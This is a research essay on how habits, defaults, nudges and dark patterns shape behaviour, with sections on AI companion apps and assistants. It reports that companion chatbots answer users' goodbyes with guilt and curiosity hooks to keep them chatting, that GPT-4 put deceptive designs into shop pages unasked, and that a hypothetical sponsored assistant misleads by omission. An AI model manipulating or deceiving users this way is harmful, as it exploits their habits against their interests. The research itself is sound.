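*Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviewed a series of such experiments and concluded that people mindlessly apply overlearned social behaviour, including politeness and reciprocity, to computers. That would make politeness to a computer a habit in the sense used here. Nass and Byron Reeves offered an evolutionary explanation, that the brain responds to social cues without checking where they come from because only living creatures behaved socially for most of human history. If so, thirty years of experience with computers should not change how people respond to these cues.

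Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people, following the original scripts, and the ratings averaged 5.7 on both computers. The original study had only ten people in each group, and studies that small often exaggerate an effect. Heyselaar suspects that the novelty has worn off, because hardly anyone in the early 1990s had used a computer that behaved socially. Participants may instead have been polite on both computers because people now assume that all computers share data. That would explain why both groups gave ratings like those of the polite group in 1994, although comparing scores across decades and countries is risky.

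Other attempts have also had mixed results. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one attempt, in 2020, to find a similar effect with a robot, and it failed. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated a 2019 study of chatbots that write in a conversational, human style. The style still strengthened people's sense of a social presence, but the effects were generally smaller than before. Gambino, Fox and Ratan, in *Building a Stronger CASA*, argue that the theory needs revising because people and technologies have both changed.

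Most people are not courteous to AI systems in ordinary use. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified users' tone in 250,000 conversations and found it blunt (terse commands with no softening language) in 81.5 percent, polite in 5.6 percent and deferential in 0.4 percent. But someone who never types "please" when asking for a spreadsheet formula may behave differently with a chatbot that has just asked about her day.

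People also drop some of their habits from human conversation when they talk to machines, which can make them easier to influence. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's view, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people think an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in arguing with it, and by not arguing they also stop defending their own view.

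### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or confidants, so people have more reason to be polite to them than to a spreadsheet assistant. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users try to leave.

The researchers first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot by searching conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found at least one in 23.2 percent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5 percent of 20,810 with Flourish, a wellbeing app. The figure was 11.8 percent of 2,198 conversations in an earlier experiment on loneliness. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the longest ones. Part of that increase may come from the method,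 because longer conversations contain more messages in which one of the expressions could appear. Unlike closing the window, saying goodbye alerts the app that the user is about to leave while it still has time to reply.

The researchers then audited six popular apps, collecting 200 replies to goodbyes from each. Two of them sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?")
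- implying that leaving will hurt the chatbot ("I exist solely for you, remember?")
- pressing the user to answer a question
- hinting at something the user will miss ("before you go, I want to say one more thing")
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm
- carrying on as though the user had not said goodbye.

PolyBuzz used at least one of these tactics in 59 percent of its replies, Talkie in 57 percent, Replika in 31 percent, Character.ai in 26.5 percent and Chai in 13.5 percent. Flourish, which focuses on mental health and is run by a public benefit corporation, never did.

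An earlier version of the paper put the overall rate at 43 percent. The later version gives 37.4 percent, or 374 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish. With Flourish included, the rate is 31 percent. The announcement of a later talk by De Freitas (2026), *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, gives "over one-third", which matches the 37.4 percent. De Freitas said in Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that the researchers had expected far less.

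In the audit, a language model, GPT-4o, wrote the user's side of each conversation instead of a person, and the researchers' program sent a standard goodbye after four exchanges. The manipulative replies therefore did not depend on a long relationship, but the audit did not measure how often they appear when real people have been talking to the same companion for months. On some of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and users of Character.ai create characters themselves, so some clingy replies may have come from characters that somebody wrote to be clingy.

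De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers asked for these replies or training produced them, much as training on users' ratings can produce flattery. This matters because the replies count as exploitation only if the apps send them because of their effect on users. Developers have a motive to prolong conversations, since they earn money from subscriptions, extra features or advertising, and longer use helps with all of these. But that motive doesn't prove that the apps send the replies for this reason.

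### What people do when the chatbot will not let go

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant then chose one of three goodbyes to send, and Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages from the audit. Participants could then click a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid them for the extra minutes but didn't tell them so in advance.

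In a later experiment, 1,137 other people each read one of these exchanges, presented as coming from a fictional company's app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, among other things. The table shows the audit alongside the two experiments. Its second column gives each tactic's share of the manipulative replies, some of which used more than one tactic.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share in audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
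|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Hurt by the user leaving | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Something to miss | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The often-repeated figure of "up to 14 times" refers to the reply hinting that the user would miss something, which raised the average number of messages from 0.23 to 3.60. The multiple is so large because people sent almost no messages after a neutral farewell. The same hint kept people in the conversation about 80 seconds longer.

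The researchers asked participants how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain why they sent more messages and words after each of the five replies, but not why they spent more time. Angry participants mostly wrote a short rebuke, such as "Are you threatening me?", and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase.

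Feelings that people report afterwards are weak evidence about causes, but another experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the finding about curiosity. It compared the hint with a neutral farewell after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. Among those who had chatted for 15 minutes, the hint raised curiosity from 52 to 68 out of 100, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. The hint worked equally well after 5 minutes, so it did not need a relationship to build on. (These three experiments include 3,458 people, though the paper's abstract gives a total of 3,300.)

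Politeness is closer to a habit than curiosity or anger is. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. People were polite in about 43 percent of them, even though they said again in three quarters that they were leaving. One participant, whose chatbot had pretended to hold on to them, offered to come back: "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

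By convention, people end a conversation by exchanging goodbyes, and then both are free to go. If one person answers a goodbye with a question, leaving without replying feels rude, so the other replies and tries again to leave. A chatbot can exploit this convention by never saying goodbye back. The researchers measured curiosity and anger as possible causes of people staying, but not politeness. They found from reading the conversations that many people were polite while they stayed, but this is weaker evidence that politeness kept them there than a direct measurement would be.

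The researchers had also told participants to say goodbye, so they were not leaving for reasons of their own. Someone with a train to catch might ignore the hint, while someone lying awake at midnight might stay much longer than 80 seconds. She is worse off by her own standards if she meant to go to sleep and stayed because she felt she had to answer, but she may not be if she was lonely and glad of the excuse.

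The risk to the company depends on the tactic. People who read about a chatbot that grabbed the user or pleaded with them were much more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others, and to think the company deserved a lawsuit. After the first experiment, some participants discussed Jessie on Reddit and compared it to a possessive former partner. But the hint at something the user would miss did the company no measurable harm. Readers rated it more manipulative than a neutral farewell but were no more inclined to quit. A company that tested all five replies and kept the one that held people longest without driving them away would therefore choose the hint. Fear of losing customers would protect users from grabbing and pleading, but not from the most effective tactic.

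### Misleading people without a false statement

"I want to say one more thing" makes people curious because they assume it will be worth hearing. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that conversation depends on such assumptions. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperative, which means roughly that the speaker gives as much information as the purpose requires and no more, says only what they believe and have grounds for, stays relevant, and is clear. When a remark seems to fall short, listeners look for a meaning that would make it cooperative.

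In Grice's best-known example, a professor writes a reference for a student who has applied for a job in philosophy. The letter praises only the student's English and regular attendance. The reader reasons that the professor knows the student's work and knows that the reader wants to hear about it, so the professor must think the student is no good at philosophy but be unwilling to write it down.

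The professor expects the reader to see through the letter, but a speaker can also leave something out and rely on the listener not to notice. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) gives the example of someone who compliments the parts she liked in a friend's poem and does not mention the rest. This is usually kind, but an assistant that earns a commission can use the same technique for profit.

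Suppose a runner asks a shopping assistant which of three pairs of headphones she should buy. The assistant recommends the first pair and says that it resists sweat and has good reviews. Both statements are true, but they also apply to the other two pairs, one of which is cheaper and would suit her better. She concludes that the first pair is the best of the three, because a cooperative adviser who knew of a better one would have mentioned it.

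Her mistake can be large even if she is a little suspicious. Say that a cooperative assistant always names the best pair, and that a paid one names whichever pair has a sponsor, which is equally likely to be any of the three. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that this assistant is paid, her confidence that it has named the best pair should be

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.93

If a sponsor did pay for the assistant's recommendation, the true figure is one in three, the same as if she had picked a pair at random. Someone who checked the answer for errors would find none. Telling her plainly about the payment would lower her confidence to one in three, provided she takes this in when she reads the answer.

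People would get little from conversation if they questioned every omission, so assuming good faith is a sensible rule of thumb. The participants who read Li and Yin's made-up explanations relied on a similar one.

Rules about accuracy may offer less protection here than they do against outright falsehood. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It moved beliefs substantially in both directions. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative than those who heard the case against it did, so it had not lost their good faith by misleading them. When the researchers told the model to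 use only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies.

That is encouraging about conspiracies, but few true statements support a false conspiracy theory. A seller of headphones has many true things to say, because almost any product on the market has some real merit. Telling the assistant to be accurate would not change the sponsored answer to the runner. Telling it to mention anything that would change her choice would help more, but compliance would be much harder to check, because a checker would need to know what the assistant left out and what the runner cares about.

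### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

The best field evidence suggests that covert persuasion by a chatbot has little effect on political opinions, although the examples above suggest that a chatbot could quietly lead its users almost anywhere. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 American voters who used it in daily life. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants kept an ordinary chatbot. Eight weeks later, some of this second group also had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

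If support for a basic income of $1,500 a month is counted as a vote, eight weeks of hidden arguments shifted 1 percent of votes, with a margin of error that includes zero. The single open conversation shifted 21 percent. On a finer scale made from three questions, the hidden arguments had a small, barely statistically significant effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income, and did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the participants had encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Even then, 40 percent never encountered it. But this explains only part of the difference. The researchers estimate that among people who did receive a hidden argument, the effect was about twice the overall average, but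 still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

The hidden arguments were also brief. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of AI's advantage over human persuaders to how much information it can supply quickly, and a passing remark can't contain much. Timing probably mattered too. Velez and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the open conversation, whereas most hidden arguments were days or weeks old by the final survey. In a separate test on the same platform, a chatbot that praised social media changed people's views of it, but about two fifths of the effect had faded three weeks later.

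Participants who received the hidden arguments were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people but also lose more users. Velez and colleagues note that they deliberately kept their instructions restrained and that a company could also train a model to be more persuasive, so a determined company might have a larger effect. But they chose a subject on which few people have firm views, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive ones.

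### Why habits may be different

Influencing opinions differs from exploiting habits in how the influence works, not in whether it affects what people say or what they do. Open persuasion can change actions as well as opinions. In one of the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised nearly three times as much real money for charity as professional canvassers did. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process. A user who reads a hidden argument for basic income can still disagree with it, whereas "You're leaving already?" gives her no argument to reject.

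Opportunities to exploit a goodbye are also more frequent. Velez and colleagues' chatbot would have brought up basic income about 34 times in 1,000 conversations, while De Freitas and colleagues' datasets suggest that users would say goodbye in 115 to 232 of them. Users do this on their own, so the company doesn't have to steer the conversation towards a goodbye. The effect also doesn't have to last. A changed opinion helps a campaign only if it lasts until the vote, but an app that keeps someone for another minute has gained that minute even if she forgets the exchange by morning.

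The stealth experiment suggests that the farewell studies may overstate how well manipulative farewells work in daily life. It found an effect in daily life about a tenth as large as in a conversation arranged by researchers, and all the evidence that manipulative farewells work comes from arranged conversations. Each participant also met the tactic only once. Drivers in the study by Sagheb and colleagues learned to deal with an aggressive car within a few dozen encounters. Similarly, a user who has stayed several times for "one more thing" and heard nothing interesting may learn to close the app without replying, or she may just as well stop noticing that she always stays. De Freitas and colleagues call for further research on repeated exposure over a long period and on the effects on adolescents, who make up a large share of the users.

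## Defaults, dark patterns and habitual clicking

A companion app has to send the right reply at the right moment to keep a user who has said goodbye, but a video service that renews every month unless the customer cancels can keep her without sending anything. Forms, shops and apps influence people largely in the second way, through pre-ticked boxes, prominent buttons and the other items on a list.

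### Why people keep the default

*Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) sets out three explanations for why people keep defaults. The first is that switching takes effort, because people have to work out what they want and may have to fill in a form. The second is that people may assume whoever chose the default thought it was the best option. The third is that the default becomes a *reference point*. People treat it as something they already own, so switching feels like giving something up, and losses tend to weigh more than gains of the same size.

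Researchers asked adults to imagine that a contractor had renovated their home and fitted either cheap, inefficient incandescent light bulbs or expensive, efficient fluorescent ones. The contractor offered to swap the bulbs for free. 43.8 percent of people chose incandescent bulbs when those were already in place, compared with only 20.2 percent when the fluorescent bulbs were.

Participants also wrote down their thoughts before choosing. They tended to list more points in favour of the bulbs they already had, and to list them earlier, and this difference accounted statistically for the effect of the default. In a later experiment, changing the order in which people considered the arguments weakened the effect. The thoughts therefore probably influenced the choice, rather than only justifying it afterwards.

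The first experiment found no sign of the other two explanations, effort and implied advice, but it was unlikely to detect either. The bulbs were imaginary, so swapping them took no work. To measure implied advice, the researchers asked people whether they had chosen a bulb because the contractor seemed to want it, and Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study suggests that people may not know why they chose as they did.

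*Default as advice?* tested the role of implied advice more directly by asking 1,076 people to make hypothetical decisions about Dutch pension funds. Preselecting an option raised the share who chose it by 19 to 28 percentage points. When the researchers removed the suggestion of advice, preselection still raised that share by 11 to 22 points. Implied advice seems to explain part of the effect. The rest could come from the effort of changing the selection or from people using the preselected option as a reference point.

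*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Two trained coders judged how far each study's default relied on ease, implied advice or a sense of ownership. Defaults had larger effects where they relied more on advice or ownership, while ease made no clear difference. The researchers caution that the effort of opting out may still matter, because few of the studies varied it much. Governments and companies can make opting out much easier or harder. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

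The explanations for why defaults work call for different remedies. If effort keeps a woman on an expensive phone tariff, an easier form will help her leave. If she takes the tariff as advice given in good faith, an easier form won't help, because she sees no reason to use it. If the default has changed which arguments come to mind first, she will feel that she weighed the options for herself. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite evidence that defaults work less well when people distrust whoever set them, so an assistant that people trust can probably set stronger defaults than a web form.

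### Retirement savings in the long run

The most influential evidence on defaults comes from the 401(k), an American retirement account that employees pay into from their salaries. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied a company that stopped asking new employees to join its plan and began enrolling them unless they declined. Participation was 86 percent among employees hired after the change and 49 percent among those hired in the year before it. Most of the new participants also kept the default contribution of 3 percent of pay.

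The gap narrows with time because many employees who have to sign up themselves eventually do. A chart in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that participation among workers hired before automatic enrolment rose from about 25 percent in their first month to about 80 percent by their twentieth.

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, estimated how much the defaults add to people's savings. They studied nine companies that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation (contributions rise each year unless the employee objects), or both, and compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. On average, the automatic features raised long-run saving by 0.6 percent of income. A simpler method, which extrapolates from the first year and assumes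 that 85 percent of employees accept the yearly increases, gives 2.6 percent. For someone who earns $50,000, the two estimates come to $300 and $1,300 a year.

Choi and colleagues give four reasons for the gap:

- Employees without the automatic features raised their own contributions faster, and so caught up.
- Many people refused the yearly increases. In a larger sample of 21 plans, only 43 percent accepted the first increase and 29 percent the third.
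- Many left before they had earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions.
- When people left a job, they withdrew 42 percent of the money in their accounts as cash.

The sample of nine companies is small, and the estimate assumes that people who change jobs find a similar plan and behave as they did before. The acceptance rates may also be unusually low. Vanguard, a large administrator of such plans, reports rates of 60 percent or more. At those rates, the combined effect of automatic enrolment and escalation rises from 0.8 to 1.1 percent of income, which is still modest.

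This is consistent with Madrian and Shea. A default can strongly affect what people do this month but have little effect on their wealth ten years later, because they get many chances in between to undo it. People also abandon a default that they dislike enough. Beshears, Guo and colleagues found in *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* that only a quarter of employees had kept that unusually high rate after a year. A company that wants to profit from a default therefore does better with one that people will tolerate or forget, and it may need only a few months of their inaction.

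### What forgotten subscriptions are worth

Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, studied what subscribers do when the default is reversed. When a payment card expires or is lost, the customer usually has to enter the replacement card's details to keep a subscription. In that month, doing nothing ends the subscription instead of renewing it.

The researchers used American card records from 2017 to 2021 for ten popular services, which they cannot name under their agreement with the card network. The share of original subscribers who remained fell by about 2 percentage points in an ordinary month, but by about 8 points a month for two months around a card replacement. Purchases of petrol and groceries recovered fully on the new card, which suggests that people were not moving their spending to another one.

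To estimate what this is worth to the companies, Einav and colleagues built a model in which the value of a service to each customer drifts over time:

value next month = ρ × value this month + random change

The value here is what the service is worth to her minus its price, and ρ sets how long her interest lasts. A fully attentive customer cancels as soon as the value falls below zero. In the model, she pays attention in any given month only with probability λ, except when her card changes. If she loses interest for good, the average number of unwanted payments before she cancels is

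(1 − λ) ÷ λ

The average estimate of λ was 0.18, which gives between four and five unwanted payments. For the service with the least attentive customers, λ was 0.045, which gives about 21.

Inattention raised the subscription companies' revenue by an average of 87 percent, according to the model. The increase was 14 percent for one service and 230 percent for another. Subscriptions to the second service lasted 14.2 months on average, but would have lasted 3.9 months if customers had paid attention every month.

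Customers may instead know that they are still paying but find cancelling too much trouble. A model built on that assumption matches the card records as closely as the inattention model for half of the services and slightly less closely for the rest. Under this model, the estimated average gain in revenue is 120 percent. Einav and colleagues think inattention matters more, though they call the evidence circumstantial. They point to a survey in which nearly 90 percent of people underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions.

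Both estimates treat the original set of subscribers as fixed. But in a newspaper experiment that the researchers cite, fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically, so some customers expect that they will forget to cancel. Some people who let their subscriptions lapse probably also did so by oversight and still wanted the service. About a fifth of the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more came back during the 25-month study.

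The figures show that companies have a strong incentive to use automatic renewal, but not why any of the ten adopted it. Automatic renewal is convenient for customers who want to keep the service. By the definition used here, it exploits customers who don't want the service if the company keeps automatic renewal because they forget to cancel. A company could separate the two groups by asking customers every six months whether they want to continue. Einav and colleagues estimate that this would remove 45 percent of the extra revenue from inattention.

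### How much nudges do

Defaults are one kind of nudge, and researchers disagree sharply about how well nudges work in general. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined more than 440 results from over 200 studies and reported an average effect of *d* = 0.43, where *d* is the difference between the groups with and without the nudge, divided by how much individuals vary. If half the customers in a cafeteria would take a salad without a nudge, an effect of this size would raise that to about 70 percent.

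Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and estimated an average effect of 0.04, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14. In the cafeteria, an effect of that size would raise the share from 50 to 52 percent.

The two estimates differ because of *publication bias*, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often. Suppose that 1,000 teams each test a useless nudge, and that their results vary by chance with a standard error of 0.2. If journals publish only the significantly positive results, about 25 papers will appear, with an average effect of about 0.47. With studies large enough to cut the standard error to 0.05, about 25 papers would still appear, but their average effect would be only 0.12. Bias is therefore a likely reason when small studies report much larger effects than big ones,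 and statisticians can use this pattern to estimate what the average would be without the bias. Small studies can also have larger effects for other reasons, such as researchers delivering the nudge more carefully.

The reanalysis is less conclusive against nudges than its title suggests. For all nudges together, the data fitted "no average effect" and "some average effect" about equally well. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the average effect rose to 0.11, with weak evidence that it was real. There was strong evidence against an average effect for nudges that only supply information. The evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a choice, a group that includes defaults.

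Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the same data and also got averages close to zero. They named defaults as one of the few nudges they would expect to have large and consistent effects.

Better evidence comes from nudge units, teams that test nudges for governments, because their records include the trials that failed. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, describe a study by DellaVigna and Linos of 126 trials from two such units, covering 23 million people. The nudges raised the desired behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. Even the smaller figure may be somewhat too high, because Maier and colleagues found signs that results in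 the wrong direction were missing, perhaps because researchers chose which outcomes to report. They call this evidence only suggestive. Still, an effect of 1.4 points would give a shopping site with ten million visitors 140,000 more acceptances.

*Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reviews the dispute and adds an estimate from preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to a method and analysis beforehand.

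| Studies | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Published nudge studies, uncorrected | 0.43 |
| The same, corrected by Maier and colleagues | 0.04 |
| The same, with three other corrections | −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08 |
| Preregistered nudge studies | 0.23 |
| Published default studies, uncorrected | 0.68 |

The last row comes from Jachimowicz and colleagues. In studies with a yes-or-no choice, the default changed the choices of an average of 27 people in a hundred. This average is uncorrected, like the 0.43, but the result for defaults holds up better under at least one check, a correction called trim and fill, which adds studies that seem to be missing when results are lopsided. The correction lowered the average effect of nudges in general to 0.08 but raised the average effect of defaults to 0.80. Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution about their publication-bias checks because the results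 varied so much, so the 0.80 is not reliable. The check does suggest that defaults don't look strong just because of small studies that found large effects by chance.

Defaults probably hold up better because they take effect even when people don't notice them, whereas a leaflet works only if someone notices it, believes it and acts on it. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* ("sludge" is friction that makes an action harder) reports results that fit this explanation. The average effect was 0.58 for defaults and 0.67 for added inconvenience, with wide margins of error, but only 0.27 for highlighting information.

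Defaults sometimes fail. Of the 58 results that Jachimowicz and colleagues combined, ten showed no significant effect and two showed the opposite of the intended effect. Szaszi and colleagues' 2025 review describes a trial in which some people received a colonoscopy appointment by post and others had to arrange their own. Attendance was 22 percent lower among those who were sent an appointment. A subscription renews if the customer does nothing, but these people still had to make the effort to attend, so the default could not work through inaction.

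### Decoys on the wine shelf

A *decoy* is an option that few people will choose but that influences their choice among the others. Suppose a shopper cannot decide between a good, expensive wine and a cheap, mediocre one. The shop adds a third bottle that costs more than the good wine and tastes slightly worse. She has no reason to buy it, but it makes the good wine look like a bargain. In many laboratory experiments, people chose an option more often when a decoy like this was added. Attempts to repeat these experiments have found the effect mainly when the options are described in numbers.

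Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, looked for the decoy effect in 3.6 million wine purchases by holders of a British grocery chain's loyalty card. They took prices from the sales records and measured quality by customer ratings on Vivino, a wine app. They picked 20 pairs of popular wines that sold about equally well, where one wine was rated higher and the other was cheaper. To work out what else had been on the shelf, they listed the wines that sold in the same shop on the same day.

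The cheaper wine's share of a pair's sales rose from 50 to about 52 percent when the other wines were, on average, both worse and more expensive than it. The better wine's share rose to about 51 percent when the other wines were worse and more expensive than that one. The researchers estimate that a shift of one to two percentage points towards the more expensive wines would have brought in about £19,000 on the shelves they analysed over three months.

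Even this small shift may not all come from decoys. Shops choose which wines to stock, and one that sells a lot of poor, expensive wine may attract different customers. The researchers adjusted for the number of wines and their average prices and ratings, but these cannot capture every difference between shops' customers.

The decoy's effect almost disappeared among frequent wine buyers. Devine and colleagues suggest that these customers may know the wines better or buy from habit. A man who picks up the same Rioja every Friday does not look at the bottle beside it, so the decoy doesn't sway him, but he would also keep buying the Rioja if the shop quietly raised the price.

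### Buttons that people press without reading

People also learn habits from interfaces. A pop-up box usually blocks what a person came for, and pressing the coloured button closes it. By the learning rule described for the rat's lever, each success raises the value of pressing that button, while reading the text first seldom adds any reward. A designer can then exploit the habit by making the coloured button select the option that costs money.

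Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to Accept?*, showed different versions of a consent box to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, who presumably cared more than most people about what they agreed to. Users agreed more often when the box resembled a standard software licence. Polite wording and buttons that stressed the choice was voluntary made them less likely to agree. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of licence agreements had trained people to accept anything that looked like one.

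People also pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, as Vance and colleagues (2018) found in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They recorded people's brain activity and eye movements as they saw the same warnings over a five-day working week, and attention only partly recovered between days. In a three-week field experiment, people also became less likely to heed warnings about what phone apps could do with their data. Warnings whose appearance kept changing lost much less of their effect. Someone who no longer notices a warning is in much the same position as someone who never received it, but the company can still show that it warned her.

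A *dark pattern* is a design that leads users to act against their own intentions or interests. For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur and colleagues used an automated program to check about 53,000 product pages on roughly 11,000 shopping sites. They found 1,818 dark patterns, on about 11 percent of the sites. On 183 sites they found deceptive messages, such as countdown clocks for offers that did not end when the time ran out. The program examined only text, so it missed patterns that depend on colour or layout, such as a greyed-out "no" button. Mathur and colleagues also identified 22 companies that supplied ready-made dark patterns that shops could install.

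Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured the effects of such designs. They offered American adults a data protection plan of doubtful value and let them believe they would have to pay for it. The control group saw a plain choice between accepting and declining. The mild version marked accepting as the recommended choice, and people who wanted to decline had to get through further screens. The aggressive version added more screens and made people wait before they could move on.

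| Design | Accepted the plan | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11.3% | – |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% | 0.38 |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% | 0.72 |

(The values of *d* are calculated from the percentages.) The aggressive version had about as large an effect as the average default. Unsurprisingly, it had a larger effect than the typical nudge, since it combined several obstacles. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version. The aggressive version also made people angry, while the mild one usually did not, so a company that wants to keep its customers has a reason to prefer mild dark patterns, much as a companion app has a reason to prefer a hint to a plea.

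In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz found that hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing were especially effective. The first two work best on people who don't read closely, but obstacles also work on people who do. So not everyone who accepted was clicking out of habit, and some may have knowingly given up on refusing.

### When an AI system sets the menu

A website can now contain dark patterns that no designer intended. *SusBench* (2025), which mainly tests whether AI agents fall for dark patterns themselves, cites research in which GPT-4 consistently put them into websites without being asked and without warning the developer. In one such experiment, Krauß and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to have GPT-4 write pages for an imaginary shop and then revise them to meet a business goal, such as selling more of a product. All 20 pages contained at least one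 deceptive design. None of the participants had asked for deception, and few objected to the result.

*Deception at Scale* (2025) examined about a thousand parts of shopping pages written by language models and found at least one deceptive pattern in more than half. This figure is not comparable with the 11 percent that Mathur and colleagues found, because they used a different method and studied whole sites. Instructions that emphasised users' interests reduced the problem, and one that appealed to human values lowered the rate by 15.3 percentage points. A shop owner who copies such a page may never notice the pattern. If she then tests different versions and keeps the one that sells most, the pattern fits the definition of exploitation when it leaves customers worse off.

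These pages treat every visitor alike. An AI system can choose the default, order and wording for each person, and change them depending on how that person responds. Suppose an airline's site can sell insurance with either a pre-ticked box or a "recommended" label, and half its customers skim the page while the other half read it.

| Customers | Accept with the box ticked | Accept with the label |
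|---|---|---|
| Those who skim | 40% | 20% |
| Those who read | 10% | 30% |
| Average | 25% | 25% |

An ordinary trial would show no difference between the two versions. A system that could identify who skimmed could show each customer the version that worked on them and sell insurance to 35 percent of customers.

Without earlier data, the system would have to show one person each version about 80 times to reliably detect a difference between 40 and 20 percent, and few people buy that many flights. But it can learn the two types of customer from other people's records. If a new customer accepts the ticked box once, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she skims from 50 to 80 percent. The next time, the system could show her the ticked box again, or it could accommodate her by putting the price of the insurance in large type because she is likely to miss it.

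There is no direct evidence that tailoring a menu to each person works this well. The savings plans, the pension forms and the pages that Luguri and Strahilevitz tested were the same for everyone in a group. The closest evidence comes from the two-square task, where a program by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues adjusted to each person's clicks and beat the best fixed schedule by a few percentage points. But that program controlled rewards, not the options on a page.

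How much a system could gain by tailoring nudges to each person depends on why their effects vary so much. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, if publication bias was severe, 95 percent of effects would lie between about −0.92 and 1.08. A system that learned lasting differences between people could do far better than an average nudge if those differences cause much of the variation, but knowing the person would help less if the variation comes from differences between settings. Szaszi and colleagues noted in 2022 that much of it may come from variation in publication bias, which tailoring could not exploit.

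Experiments show that AI assistants can steer people, but not how much personal tailoring adds to this effect. Werner and colleagues (2024) found that a conversational AI could significantly shift people's preferences between products. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. When an assistant suggested text that favoured one side, people's writing moved towards that side, and so did their answers to a later survey. Suggested text is not quite a default, since the writer has to accept it. A reply that an assistant has already drafted is closer to one, because sending it unchanged is the easiest option.

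A shopping assistant could also make more use of decoys than a wine shop can. It often shows prices and ratings as numbers side by side, the format in which laboratory decoys have worked best, and it can add a poor option to the list without stocking it. But the effect in the wine shops was small, and it would take an experiment to find out whether it would be larger in an assistant's list.

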